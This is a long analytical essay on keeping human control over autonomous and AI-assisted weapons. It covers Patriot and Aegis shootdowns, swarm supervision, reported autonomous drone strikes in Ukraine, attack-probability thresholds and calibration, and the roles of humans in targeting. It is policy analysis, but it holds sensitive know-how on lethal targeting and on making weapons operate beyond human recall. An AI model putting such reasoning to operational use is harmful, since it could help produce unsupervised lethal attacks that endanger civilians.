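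*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the official inquiry does not support this. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that people still had to make that judgment. The crew had accurate data on the aircraft's height, speed and position, but they had to work out for themselves what it was.

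A person on the *Vincennes* turned the firing key, so this was not a failed veto. It is still relevant to supervision because a person deciding whether to veto an attack has to make the same diagnosis.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | An anti-radiation missile, wrongly | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A climbing aircraft, correctly |
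| What people did | Accepted the classification | Gave an order that let the system fire | Believed a stray code and reports of a descent |
| Main failed step | Diagnosing | Acting | Diagnosing |
| Time available | About one minute | Unclear | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare Patriot and Aegis to show that two services can handle very similar automation differently. Aegis has equivalents of Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

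Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said crews' training emphasised rote drills over judgment. As a result, crews' approval of engagements could also become automatic. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track.

The Navy relied more on people. Several sailors took part in identifying each track, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might not be working. But it also told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct response, so scepticism about the equipment did not necessarily make them slower to fire.

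The comparison supports the view that training and rules affect what supervisors do. It doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer, because it rests on a few shootings in very different conditions. The manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it can't establish how that crew had learned to treat their system.

### One person and many machines

Supervisors may also have to divide their attention among several machines. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, proposed a measure called fan-out in 2003 to estimate how many one person can handle. It uses the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

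fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can handle) is 60/15 + 1 = 5. After dealing with one drone, the operator has time for four others before the first needs help again.

This is an upper limit, reached only if the drones need attention one at a time. If two need it at once, one has to wait, which may be harmless if that drone is taking photographs but fatal if it is about to fire at the wrong vehicle. The number also falls quickly as each interaction takes longer. If the operator needs a full minute to judge whether a target is lawful, the fan-out drops to 2.

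By this formula, one person with a 15-second interaction time could supervise 100 robots only if each could manage alone for nearly 25 minutes. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried another approach in its OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. The operator mostly commands groups, so a hundred robots in six groups may need about as much attention as six robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two trained operators at a US Army urban training site in November 2021. An operator using virtual reality ordered tasks such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable ground robots and drones and turned the order into instructions for them.

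An algorithm estimated the operators' workload from measurements of mental, speech, auditory and physical effort and a model of visual effort. It classified them as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, which would be just under six minutes of a three-hour mission. They completed their missions. IEEE Spectrum reports 3%, from a later paper on the research.

The timing of those minutes matters more than their number. According to ZME Science, operators were often overloaded when they had to create new tactics or reassign tasks, and less because of the number of robots. A supervisor is most likely to be needed at these moments, because the plan no longer fits events.

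The exercise also did not test whether people could identify a target correctly, which the crews in 1988 and 2003 failed to do. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and a robot that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table, so no tag could be misidentified the way an airliner can be mistaken for a fighter aircraft. The robots also sometimes lost contact with the network, and no supervisor could have stopped them while they were disconnected. The study is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm, although the researchers belonged to the team that built the system. It did not test whether that person could stop one of 100 robots from attacking the wrong target.

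### When supervision works

The extra time a slower threat allows helps if the supervisor can use it to get new evidence. Leins cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that warnings of an American nuclear attack were false. In Leins's account, Petrov had 30 minutes and understood the limits of the warning system well enough to suspect a malfunction. Rogers had less than four minutes and needed a reliable report of the airliner's altitude. Crowe recommended adding a sign to the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have given Rogers that evidence without taking any of his time.

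Patriot crews were also short of evidence. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. It recommended improving those links, repairing the faulty IFF system, giving operators more control over major system actions, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. If the system reports a missile flying down one of these corridors, the supervisor has an immediate reason to doubt that it is a missile.

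Corridors also narrow the conditions the machine has to handle. Hawley learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, which the United States built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during an attack would have been a threat. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, where the same logic was much more likely to make mistakes. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. C-RAM is easier to supervise because it usually faces one kind of threat, in one place, with a simple reason not to fire.

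Practice helps with both vigilance and diagnosis. Cowen and Williams recommend simulating emergencies regularly and giving operators tasks that keep them busy. They also prefer having operators approve actions rather than intervene only in exceptions, unless there is almost no time. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed this, but wrote that training was still too short for such a complex job. He came to doubt that people can reliably supervise complex automation at all, and concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

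Even a well-trained crew can't make up for having too little time. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force fields a system, because they depend on design choices such as what the display shows and how long the machine waits. A force can still slow the pace of operations or restrict where it uses the weapon. But if an object arrives before anyone could identify it, the supervisor can't correct the machine during the attack, so people have to make any judgments about that attack beforehand.

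## Can people keep control by deciding before launch?

A supervisor can lose the ability to stop a weapon because time runs out or the radio link fails. Link failures are common in Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's drones, so some attack drones carry software that can guide them through the last part of the flight. A pilot picks out a truck on the video feed, the software locks on to it, and the drone can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the link.

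Until recently, the two armies used machine vision on a large scale only in this final stage, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. In RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a Ukrainian drone officer, describes drones that lock on to a target and track it over the last few metres after a person has given the final command.

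In this arrangement, a person chooses one particular truck seconds before the drone hits. The claim that people keep control by deciding before launch is harder to defend as the decision becomes older and broader. A person might instead approve an attack on any truck in a field, or on anything the software recognises in a square kilometre during the next 20 minutes.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published a claim that Ukraine had already tried the broadest version. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who supplied the technology, said a military unit had tested ten AI-controlled quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. The drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then entered a "Terminator mode" in which the software searched for targets and attacked them. They had no radio link and sent back no video. "We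 just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026).

The evidence for this is thin. According to Inshe TV's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), nobody recorded the attacks. Pilots flew other drones over the area afterwards, found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and concluded that the ten drones had hit them. On an active front, something else could have hit them. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, and the defence ministry did not answer questions about it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed.

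Kokhanovskyy may also have a commercial interest in the subject. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. According to Kokhanovskyy, officials are discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. Meanwhile, Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

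If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people decided where and when the drones would search, but little else. Taken literally, "everything will be dead" includes wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom international humanitarian law protects.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to that station, where its software was to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

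The investigators gave several reasons for thinking nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and a small Nvidia computer, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so the investigators could examine the terrain images stored for navigation and the code that, they said, showed which objects the software had learned to attack.

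Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna alone does not prove that a drone selects its own target, since it could be following a programmed route. The claim of autonomy therefore depends mostly on the code, and the public account of the code comes from Ukrainian experts. Nvidia confirmed that it makes the computers that reporters photographed in two other drones, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

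People can make many decisions before launch and still make bad ones. Even if the investigators are right, a person made the most important decision here, which was to send a bomb to a petrol station in a city. Unless the station was supplying troops or otherwise contributing to military action, it was a civilian object. A pilot with a live video feed might have steered around the building, but the attack would still have been aimed at the station.

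### Three kinds of limit

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, set out what people can decide in advance. They identify the core problem as the way an autonomous weapon starts an attack. Something in its surroundings triggers it, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when. To comply with the law, that person needs reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and the ability to limit them. The report recommends combining three kinds of control:

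- **Parameters of use** restrict the weapon itself. They cover the type of target, the task, the area and duration of the operation, the size of the effects, and mechanisms that switch the weapon off or make it fail safely.
- **Controls on the environment** restrict what the weapon can meet. For example, a force might use it only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.
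- **Human–machine interaction** lets a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

The two cases from Ukraine look weak by this standard, if the accounts of them are accurate:

| Kind of limit | The ten Ukrainian drones | The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of use | One area, but anything the software found there | One petrol station, and probably only propane tanks |
| Environment | A contested front line; no public record of a check for civilians | A city, with civilians at the station |
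| Human–machine interaction | None after launch | None after launch |

Without a radio link, nobody can supervise or intervene, so the limits on the weapon and its environment have to do all the work.

### Wood's case for unsupervised weapons

Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that these limits can be enough. His example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when tanks are moving and farmers are at home. The commander can also set it to switch off after an hour. Its hardware sets further limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.

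Each choice made before launch rules out some things that could go wrong. Wood uses the philosopher Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people write the weapon's rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control depends on the policy loop. He argues that if meaningful control required live oversight of every attack, armed forces would also have to give up anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and some defences against incoming missiles.

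Mines support Wood's view that armed forces can use weapons without live oversight, but they also show why the time limit matters. A mine has a simple trigger and stays where soldiers put it, yet it can kill a farmer years after the war ends. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines largely for this reason.

Critics object that a weapon is under meaningful control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed this condition and doubted that autonomous weapons could meet it. Wood replies with the example of setting his office thermostat to a temperature that would make a visiting colleague ill. The thermostat doesn't respond to the colleague's health, but Wood still controls it, and the mistake is his. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and uses that control with gross negligence.

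This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is in control, but it also makes control easy to achieve. By this standard, whoever launched the ten drones near Bakhmut probably controlled them, even if they knew nothing about who was in the area. Whether the launch was permissible would then depend on the precautions taken. Wood accepts that more extensive precautions are needed as the time and distance between launch and impact grow.

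His argument also depends on users acting in good faith and knowing their weapon's limitations, and on the weapon not learning while in use. The last condition matters because, as the essay in Homeland Security Newswire explains, a weapon that keeps updating itself with battlefield data may stop behaving like the version that testers certified.

### How sure is sure enough?

Limits on time and place reduce the number of doubtful cases, but some remain. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, discusses one in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. It may be carrying fighters, explosives or nothing of interest.

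The two possible errors are attacking a harmless van and letting a dangerous one go. With the same evidence, making one less likely makes the other more likely. Santoro argues that a force should choose the balance in advance, when designing the system, rather than leave the choice to an operator under fire. The force should base that choice on its doctrine, its rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unexpected pattern of attacks, but would not routinely second-guess individual decisions.

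Santoro describes the trade-off only in words, but it can be turned into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the van is a true target, *C* the cost of a wrongful attack, and *M* the cost of missing a real threat. If the force attacks, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the attack is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *pM*. Attacking has the lower expected cost when:

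(1 − *p*)*C* < *pM*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *C* < *p*(*C* + *M*), so the force should attack only if:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

| Cost of a wrongful attack compared with a miss | Probability needed to attack |
|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 1% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 83% |
| 20 times | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% |

The first row matches the Patriot example, in which a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken launch would kill 10. A force that considers a wrongful attack 20 times as bad as a miss needs a probability above 20/21, or about 95%, that the target is valid.

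The rule also works in reverse. If a force sets its software to attack at 80%, it is treating a wrongful attack as only 4 times as bad as a miss. A legislator or senior commander can dispute that number more easily than the unspoken standards of a hundred operators. This supports Santoro's view that the balance should be set in advance.

But the rule compares only attacking now with not attacking. If a drone can circle for five more minutes and look again, waiting may be better than either, even when the probability is above the threshold.

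### When 96% means 50%

The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities, which means that about 96% of the vans the software gives a 96% chance of being targets really are targets. Software that is well calibrated in testing may be poorly calibrated when it is used.

Suppose the software flags 96% of vans that carry fighters and wrongly flags 4% of the others. The developers test it on 100 vans, half of which carry fighters. It flags 48 of the 50 vans with fighters and 2 of the 50 without, so 96% of the flagged vans carry fighters. This meets the 95% threshold for justifying an attack on them.

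Now a commander uses the same software in a town with 2,500 vans, of which 100 carry fighters. The software flags 96 of those and also 96 of the 2,400 harmless vans, so only half of the flagged vans carry fighters. If the software still reports 96%, the force will attack 96 harmless vans while believing it is meeting its own standard. With an attack on a harmless van weighted as 20 misses, the expected harm from attacking 100 flagged vans equals 50 × 20 = 1,000 misses, compared with 50 for holding fire.

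In this example, the software recognises vans as well in the town as it did in the test, and only the share of vans carrying fighters has changed. In a real town, smoke, rubble or van models missing from the training data might also make the software worse at recognising vans. An enemy can cause more errors by using camouflage and decoys, or by moving its fighters in vans that look like civilian vans.

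This makes controls on the environment more valuable. If a curfew takes most civilian vans off the road, a larger share of the remaining vans will carry fighters, so the same software becomes more trustworthy. Wood's commander similarly waits until the farmers have gone home. But the commander has to know roughly what is in the area, which is much easier for a stretch of open sea than for a besieged town.

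Santoro's operators could look for signs of poor calibration, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose a weapon that should be wrong in 4% of attacks makes 2 mistakes in its first 20. Even if its error rate were still 4%, it would make at least 2 mistakes in 20 attacks about 19% of the time, so the operators couldn't tell whether anything had changed. They would also need to find out about the mistakes. After the test near Bakhmut, pilots could see some of what had been destroyed, but not what the software had identified it as.

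### Proportionality is not a fixed ratio

A designer could program a fixed ratio such as 20 to 1 into the software, but the law does not provide one. Proportionality depends on the civilian harm and military advantage expected from each attack, and both vary with circumstances. Striking a van on an empty road endangers far fewer bystanders than striking it outside a hospital, and stopping it matters more if it is driving towards a crowded checkpoint than if it has broken down.

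Proportionality also applies when there is no doubt about the target. If the van certainly carries fighters, *p* is 1 and the rule always favours attacking, even if 30 children are standing next to it. The threshold addresses only mistaken identity, so a force would need to assess harm to bystanders separately.

People can make part of the proportionality assessment before launch. A commander could forbid attacks within 200 metres of a hospital, or set a low limit on the number of people the software may detect near a target. Such limits are cautious but crude. The second depends on the software detecting the people, and neither adjusts if the military advantage changes after launch. They work best if the commander sets them so strictly that any attack they allow would almost certainly be proportionate.

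### Ramos on the ridge

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, disagrees with moving the decision away from people in the fight. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes a firefight in the mountains of Khost in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers.

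Ramos's experience could support Santoro's argument that stress, fatigue and incomplete information make last-minute human judgment unreliable. Ramos had been climbing and fighting for most of a day, and the information he received was consistent but wrong. He accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but he thinks letting a machine make the decision would be a mistake.

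Ramos's reason is that ground combat is too disordered for computation. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses behaviour and context to judge which. Ramos believes that more data and computing power won't enable machines to make that judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

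Santoro argues in response that if contextual cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can in principle use them too. If a situation is too new for a well-trained model to handle, there is little reason to expect better from one exhausted person.

The first half of this answer is weaker than it seems, because a cue that a model could learn in principle may still be missing from the weapon a commander has today. People learn over a lifetime what a frightened child looks like, but a force may have no data to train a model to recognise one in a particular war. The second half holds only if the person has no more information than the machine, as Santoro himself says. Soldiers can sometimes get more by calling out, asking another unit or waiting for the child to stand up. On the ridge, a check that did not rely on the same view of the slope would probably have helped more than a calmer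 soldier or a better algorithm.

Ramos, however, gives no evidence that soldiers in close combat make fewer mistakes than software would, and his own example is a human mistake. Santoro doesn't test his proposal either. They disagree least about places with few civilians and few kinds of object, where designers can predict what a weapon will encounter. In a crowded street, Ramos has the stronger argument for now, because the probabilities are least trustworthy there and one more look can reveal the most.

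### Judgment over the life cycle

A force doesn't have to choose between the designer and the soldier. It can spread human judgment over the weapon's life cycle, from research and design to use and updating. For the white van, the work might look like this:

1. Designers choose the sensors and training data, and decide what the software does when it is unsure.
2. Testers measure how often it is wrong, and in what conditions.
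3. Commanders decide whether those conditions match the place where they want to use it, and set the area, the time limit and the permitted targets.
4. Operators activate and guide it, watch what it does and end the mission if something is wrong. If the software can change after delivery, they may also have to authorise updates.

Boulanin and colleagues also recommend that states consider human control during research, development and purchase. This approach includes people whom the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" leave out, and gives each of them a decision they are well placed to make. For example, a designer can spend months working on an error that an operator would have only seconds to notice.

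Each person may rely on someone else to check. Before the strike on the school in Minab, some staff expected the software to flag outdated intelligence, while its maker considered the data someone else's responsibility. In the van example, the designers, testers and commander could all work carefully and still kill civilians if nobody tells the commander that half the vans in the test carried fighters. The 96% figure should therefore come with a description of the conditions in which it holds.

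Human judgment is still needed at the last stage, even when it is spread across earlier ones. Operators are slower than machines, prone to automation bias and bad at monitoring for long periods. But they are the only people in the sequence who can know what has happened since launch.

### The duty to cancel

That knowledge matters legally. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty and the United States is not, but the Red Cross considers this duty binding on all states as customary law.

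Suppose a commander sends ten drones to a field, and nobody can contact them after launch. Five minutes later, an observer reports that a bus full of evacuees has driven into the field. The attack may now be unlawful, but nobody can cancel it.

The drones in Kokhanovskyy's account flew for about ten minutes before they began to search, which leaves much more time for the facts to change than an artillery shell's flight does. Nobody can cancel a shell in flight either, but it usually lands within a minute or two, on a place that someone chose. Even if the law can't require a commander to cancel an attack when that is impossible, Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means of attack. If the commander could have used a drone with a working link, or waited for an observer to confirm that the road was closed, the choice of a weapon that nobody could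 recall would be difficult to defend.

Designers could program the drone to break off if it detects a bus, or more people than expected. This would help, but only with changes that the designers foresaw and the sensors can detect. It would not let the commander act on the observer's report.

They also have to decide what the drone does when it loses its link. If it keeps searching, the enemy can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one by switching on a jammer. If it always breaks off, the jammer defeats it, which is the problem onboard guidance was meant to solve. A compromise is to let it continue only against a target that a person has already selected, and only for a short time, such as 10 seconds. At 20 metres a second, the drone would cover 200 metres in that time. A truck in an open field is unlikely to become a different kind of target in 10 seconds, although someone could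 still walk up to it. If the link fails earlier, the drone would return or come down somewhere harmless, and the force would have to give up that attack.

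## What jobs can a human do in such a system?

If a drone may finish an attack only on a truck its pilot has selected, the pilot's job is clearly to choose the truck. Many people who work with military AI have vaguer jobs. An officer who reviews target nominations might be there to catch errors, to slow the process down, to take responsibility for the result, or because a regulation requires a person. If the officer never catches an error, the review is useless as a check on the software but still satisfies the regulation.

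In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price begin by asking what job a person in an automated process should do. They write mostly about civilian algorithms, such as those that advise doctors and judges. They complain that lawmakers who require a person in the process rarely specify the job, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person has helped.

They partly blame an old way of dividing work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what each does better. Machines are better at repetitive tasks, for example, and people at improvising. Engineers call this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The lists are largely right, but they describe people and machines working separately. When the two work together, a slow person can delay a fast algorithm,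 and the algorithm's speed leaves the person no time to think about context.

### Nine roles

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person in an automated process. Each has a military equivalent:

- A *corrective* role improves the system's results. An analyst might notice that an "ammunition store" is a bakery, which is plain error correction. Or the software might be right about an enemy commander's location but know nothing of his ceasefire talks, so the analyst adjusts for the situation. The analyst might also correct a bias. Software that treats frequent changes of address as a sign of a militant will also pick out families who have fled their homes.
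- A *resilience* role limits the damage when the system fails. A Patriot operator who aborts a missile in flight is doing this.
- A *justificatory* role supplies reasons. After a strike, a commander can tell investigators why the building seemed to be a military objective. This is worth little if the commander approved it because the software ranked it highly and thought of the reasons later.
- A *dignitary* role shows respect for the people the decision affects. Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe that a machine treats people as objects when it selects them for death, however accurate it is. On this view a person should make the decision even if that person never catches a mistake.
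- An *accountability* role provides someone to answer for the result, as the captain of the USS *John S. McCain* had to after the collision.
- A *stand-in* role shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. After a scandal, a force might require a second signature on every strike without giving the second officer any new information. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop have this role.
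- A *friction* role slows the system down. Patriot batteries had this kind of brake in 2003, when the Air Force barred them from firing without its permission.
- A *warm body* role protects someone's job. Crootof and colleagues mention fighter pilots who resist the idea that drones can replace them.
- An *interface* role connects the system with the people who use it. The sailors who reported the airliner's altitude to the captain of the USS *Vincennes* had this role, and one of them got it wrong.

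One person can fill several of these roles, and not all of them are meant to make the system more accurate. A person in a "warm body" role can even make the system worse, because that role exists to benefit the person who holds it rather than the people under attack.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, proposed a shorter list in 2016. According to Crootof and colleagues, he described three human roles in selecting and engaging targets: essential operator, moral agent and fail-safe. An essential operator does work that the weapon can't function without, such as steering a drone by hand. A moral agent judges whether an attack is right. A fail-safe steps in if the system malfunctions or circumstances change. Scharre suggested that automation could take over the operator's work and free people to act as moral agents and fail-safes.

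Scharre's fail-safe closely matches the resilience role in Crootof and colleagues' list of nine. His moral agent combines adjusting to the situation, giving reasons and respecting the people affected. His essential operator has no close match among the nine, because Crootof and colleagues mainly ask why anyone would require a person when an algorithm could decide alone. Scharre leaves out the friction, stand-in and warm-body roles. An engineer may not need them, but a legislator who wants to know why a ministry promises a human in the loop also needs to consider these less flattering explanations.

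Scharre's plan also runs into one of Bainbridge's ironies, because a fail-safe needs skills that fade once a machine does the operating.

### One officer and nine jobs

Suppose a major in a headquarters approves target nominations. The software sends 200 in a ten-hour shift, which leaves three minutes for each. For each nomination, the major sees the software's summary, one image and an estimate of civilian harm. The major can reject any nomination and signs the rest.

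| Role | What the major needs | Does the post provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Evidence the software did not use, and time to study it | Barely |
| Resilience | Power to halt all the strikes, and attention to spare for noticing a fault | No |
| Justificatory | The real reasons for each nomination | Only those in the summary |
| Dignitary | Time to consider the people who would die | Barely |
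| Accountability | Information and authority that match the signature | A signature, but no say over the number or type of targets |
| Stand-in | To be there | Yes |
| Friction | Permission to let the queue grow | No |
| Warm body | A job | Yes |
| Interface | Skill at explaining the software's output to the commander | Yes, with training |

The ministry could truthfully say that a human approves every target, but the post is well suited only to the roles least related to whether a strike is a good idea.

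More time would help with correction, but it would slow the attacks. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) quotes journalist Katrina Manson's report that people using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can complete 12 in an hour, and the force needs seven officers to keep up with 80.

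Seven officers would restore the checking without slowing anything down, which is fine if their job is to correct errors. But if the aim is to slow the strikes down, for instance because 1,000 lawful strikes in a day could still kill too many civilians, extra reviewers work against it. The government would have to cap the number of strikes or impose a pause.

The job of correcting errors can also conflict with the job of signing for a decision and being accountable for it. Checking improves when several people do it independently. If three reviewers each catch 30% of the wrong targets, and their misses are statistically independent, together they catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But then no single reviewer is responsible for the approval, and a commander who signs for all three has done none of the checking.

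Blame may also make someone a worse checker. A major who expects punishment for a bad strike has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss, even though engineers need to hear about it to fix the software. The major may also find it safer to follow the software than to overrule it and be wrong.

Resilience requires yet another kind of attention. Someone has to notice patterns across target nominations, such as a sudden rise in nominations near schools, and a person focused on one nomination at a time is badly placed to see them.

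A force could divide these jobs among several people. Analysts with their own imagery would check the targets, a watch officer with no queue of targets to review would look for patterns and have the power to halt the strikes, and the commander would set the limits, give the reasons and sign. This takes more staff, and a force that bought the software so that 20 people could do the work of 2,000 may not want to add them.

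Even a person whose only job is to correct a system's errors may miss many of them. Crootof and colleagues describe an automated system in Michigan that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. If the gap is even roughly right, they made a large difference but still let through an error rate that no force should accept for air strikes. Standards such as meaningful human control try to specify how well someone must perform a role, which naming the role doesn't do.

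### Elephant drivers

Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, would separate the people who look after the AI from those who fight with it. They take the idea from ancient armies, in which a driver called a mahout controlled the elephant while soldiers fought from a tower on its back. Their version has several parts:

1. Each weapon can use several AI models with different designs or training.
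2. Human "AI operators", some distance from the fighting, watch how the models behave, including the activity inside their neural networks. They replace a model that is doing badly.
3. Software "proxy operators" near the weapons learn by shadowing the human ones, and take over if jamming cuts the link.
4. If the models behave abnormally, or run too long without human supervision, a simpler program with fixed rules withdraws the weapons.
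5. The soldier supervises the weapons and plans the mission without having to manage the software.

Feldman and colleagues contrast this with a force that puts the same model in every weapon. An enemy who learns to fool the model can defeat every weapon that uses it, and the soldier can't change the model. They compare this to the siege of Megara in 266 BC, when the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at the besiegers' elephants. The elephants had never met anything like this and fled. Afterwards, the king who owned them housed his elephants with pigs.

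The proposal gives correction and resilience to people who have the time and tools for them, which the major does not. But it is a concept, and Feldman and colleagues report no trial of it. A model can also run normally and still mark a school as a target because its data are out of date, and a display of its neural activity would probably show nothing wrong. The proxies learn from how people handled earlier situations, so they are least reliable in new ones, where a human operator would be most useful. Feldman and colleagues accept that a proxy may drift from the rules, so they add the program that withdraws the weapons.

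The jobs of technician and fighter can overlap. Feldman and colleagues suggest that in very special conditions a force might switch on models with unrestricted targeting, under direct human control. That switch changes whom the weapon may attack, so the decision belongs to a commander, even if it looks like a software choice.

### From deciding to setting policy

Annett and Giordano set out five levels of increasing system autonomy and describe the person's job at each one. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels concentrate on what the computer does.

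| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Decides directly |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, makes predictions and shapes plans | Decides, but relies on the AI |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and intervenes |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts by itself within a defined mission | Designs and authorises in advance |
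| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Sets strategy, away from the moment of action |

The major is at level 2 and still makes the decision, but the ranking has influenced it before the major starts reading. By level 4, people set the policy that governs attacks instead of deciding on each one.

Annett and Giordano argue that human judgment moves to an earlier stage rather than disappearing. They think the danger comes more from weak human engagement than from autonomy itself. They also regret the loss of friction, which used to force people to pause and reflect. They would adjust the level to each mission's risk and add checkpoints and decision logs.

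Their table is useful for describing a post, but they offer no measurements to show where one level ends and the next begins. Some roles also work better than others when moved to an earlier stage. A minister who approves a policy in March can answer for it and give reasons for it, but cannot notice then a change that happens in June, such as a particular building becoming a school.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

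Scharre calls a team in which people direct machines a "centaur", after the half-human, half-horse creature of myth. In the podcast Conversations on Strategy, he described a joint cognitive system with the human on top. The usual evidence is chess, where people working with programs once beat both people and programs playing alone. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* uses the same analogy to argue for mixed teams in military planning. But Crootof and colleagues say only that the chess teams did better "for at least some time". A human partner's contribution can shrink as the software improves. Chess also differs from war in having fixed rules and a board that both players can see.

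Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the opposite arrangement in much of land and naval warfare, with AI directing humans. They compare this to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, with AI as the head. They argue that AI is better at thinking tasks than robots are at physical ones. Software can already rank targets, but robots struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun, so officers may be easier to replace than soldiers.

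Humans can do physical work directed by software, as they already do in Amazon's warehouses. The software assigns each item to the spot where it will be quickest to collect, so workers can't find anything without a handheld device to direct them. A military equivalent would be a gun crew that hauls and loads the shells while software chooses the targets and aims the gun.

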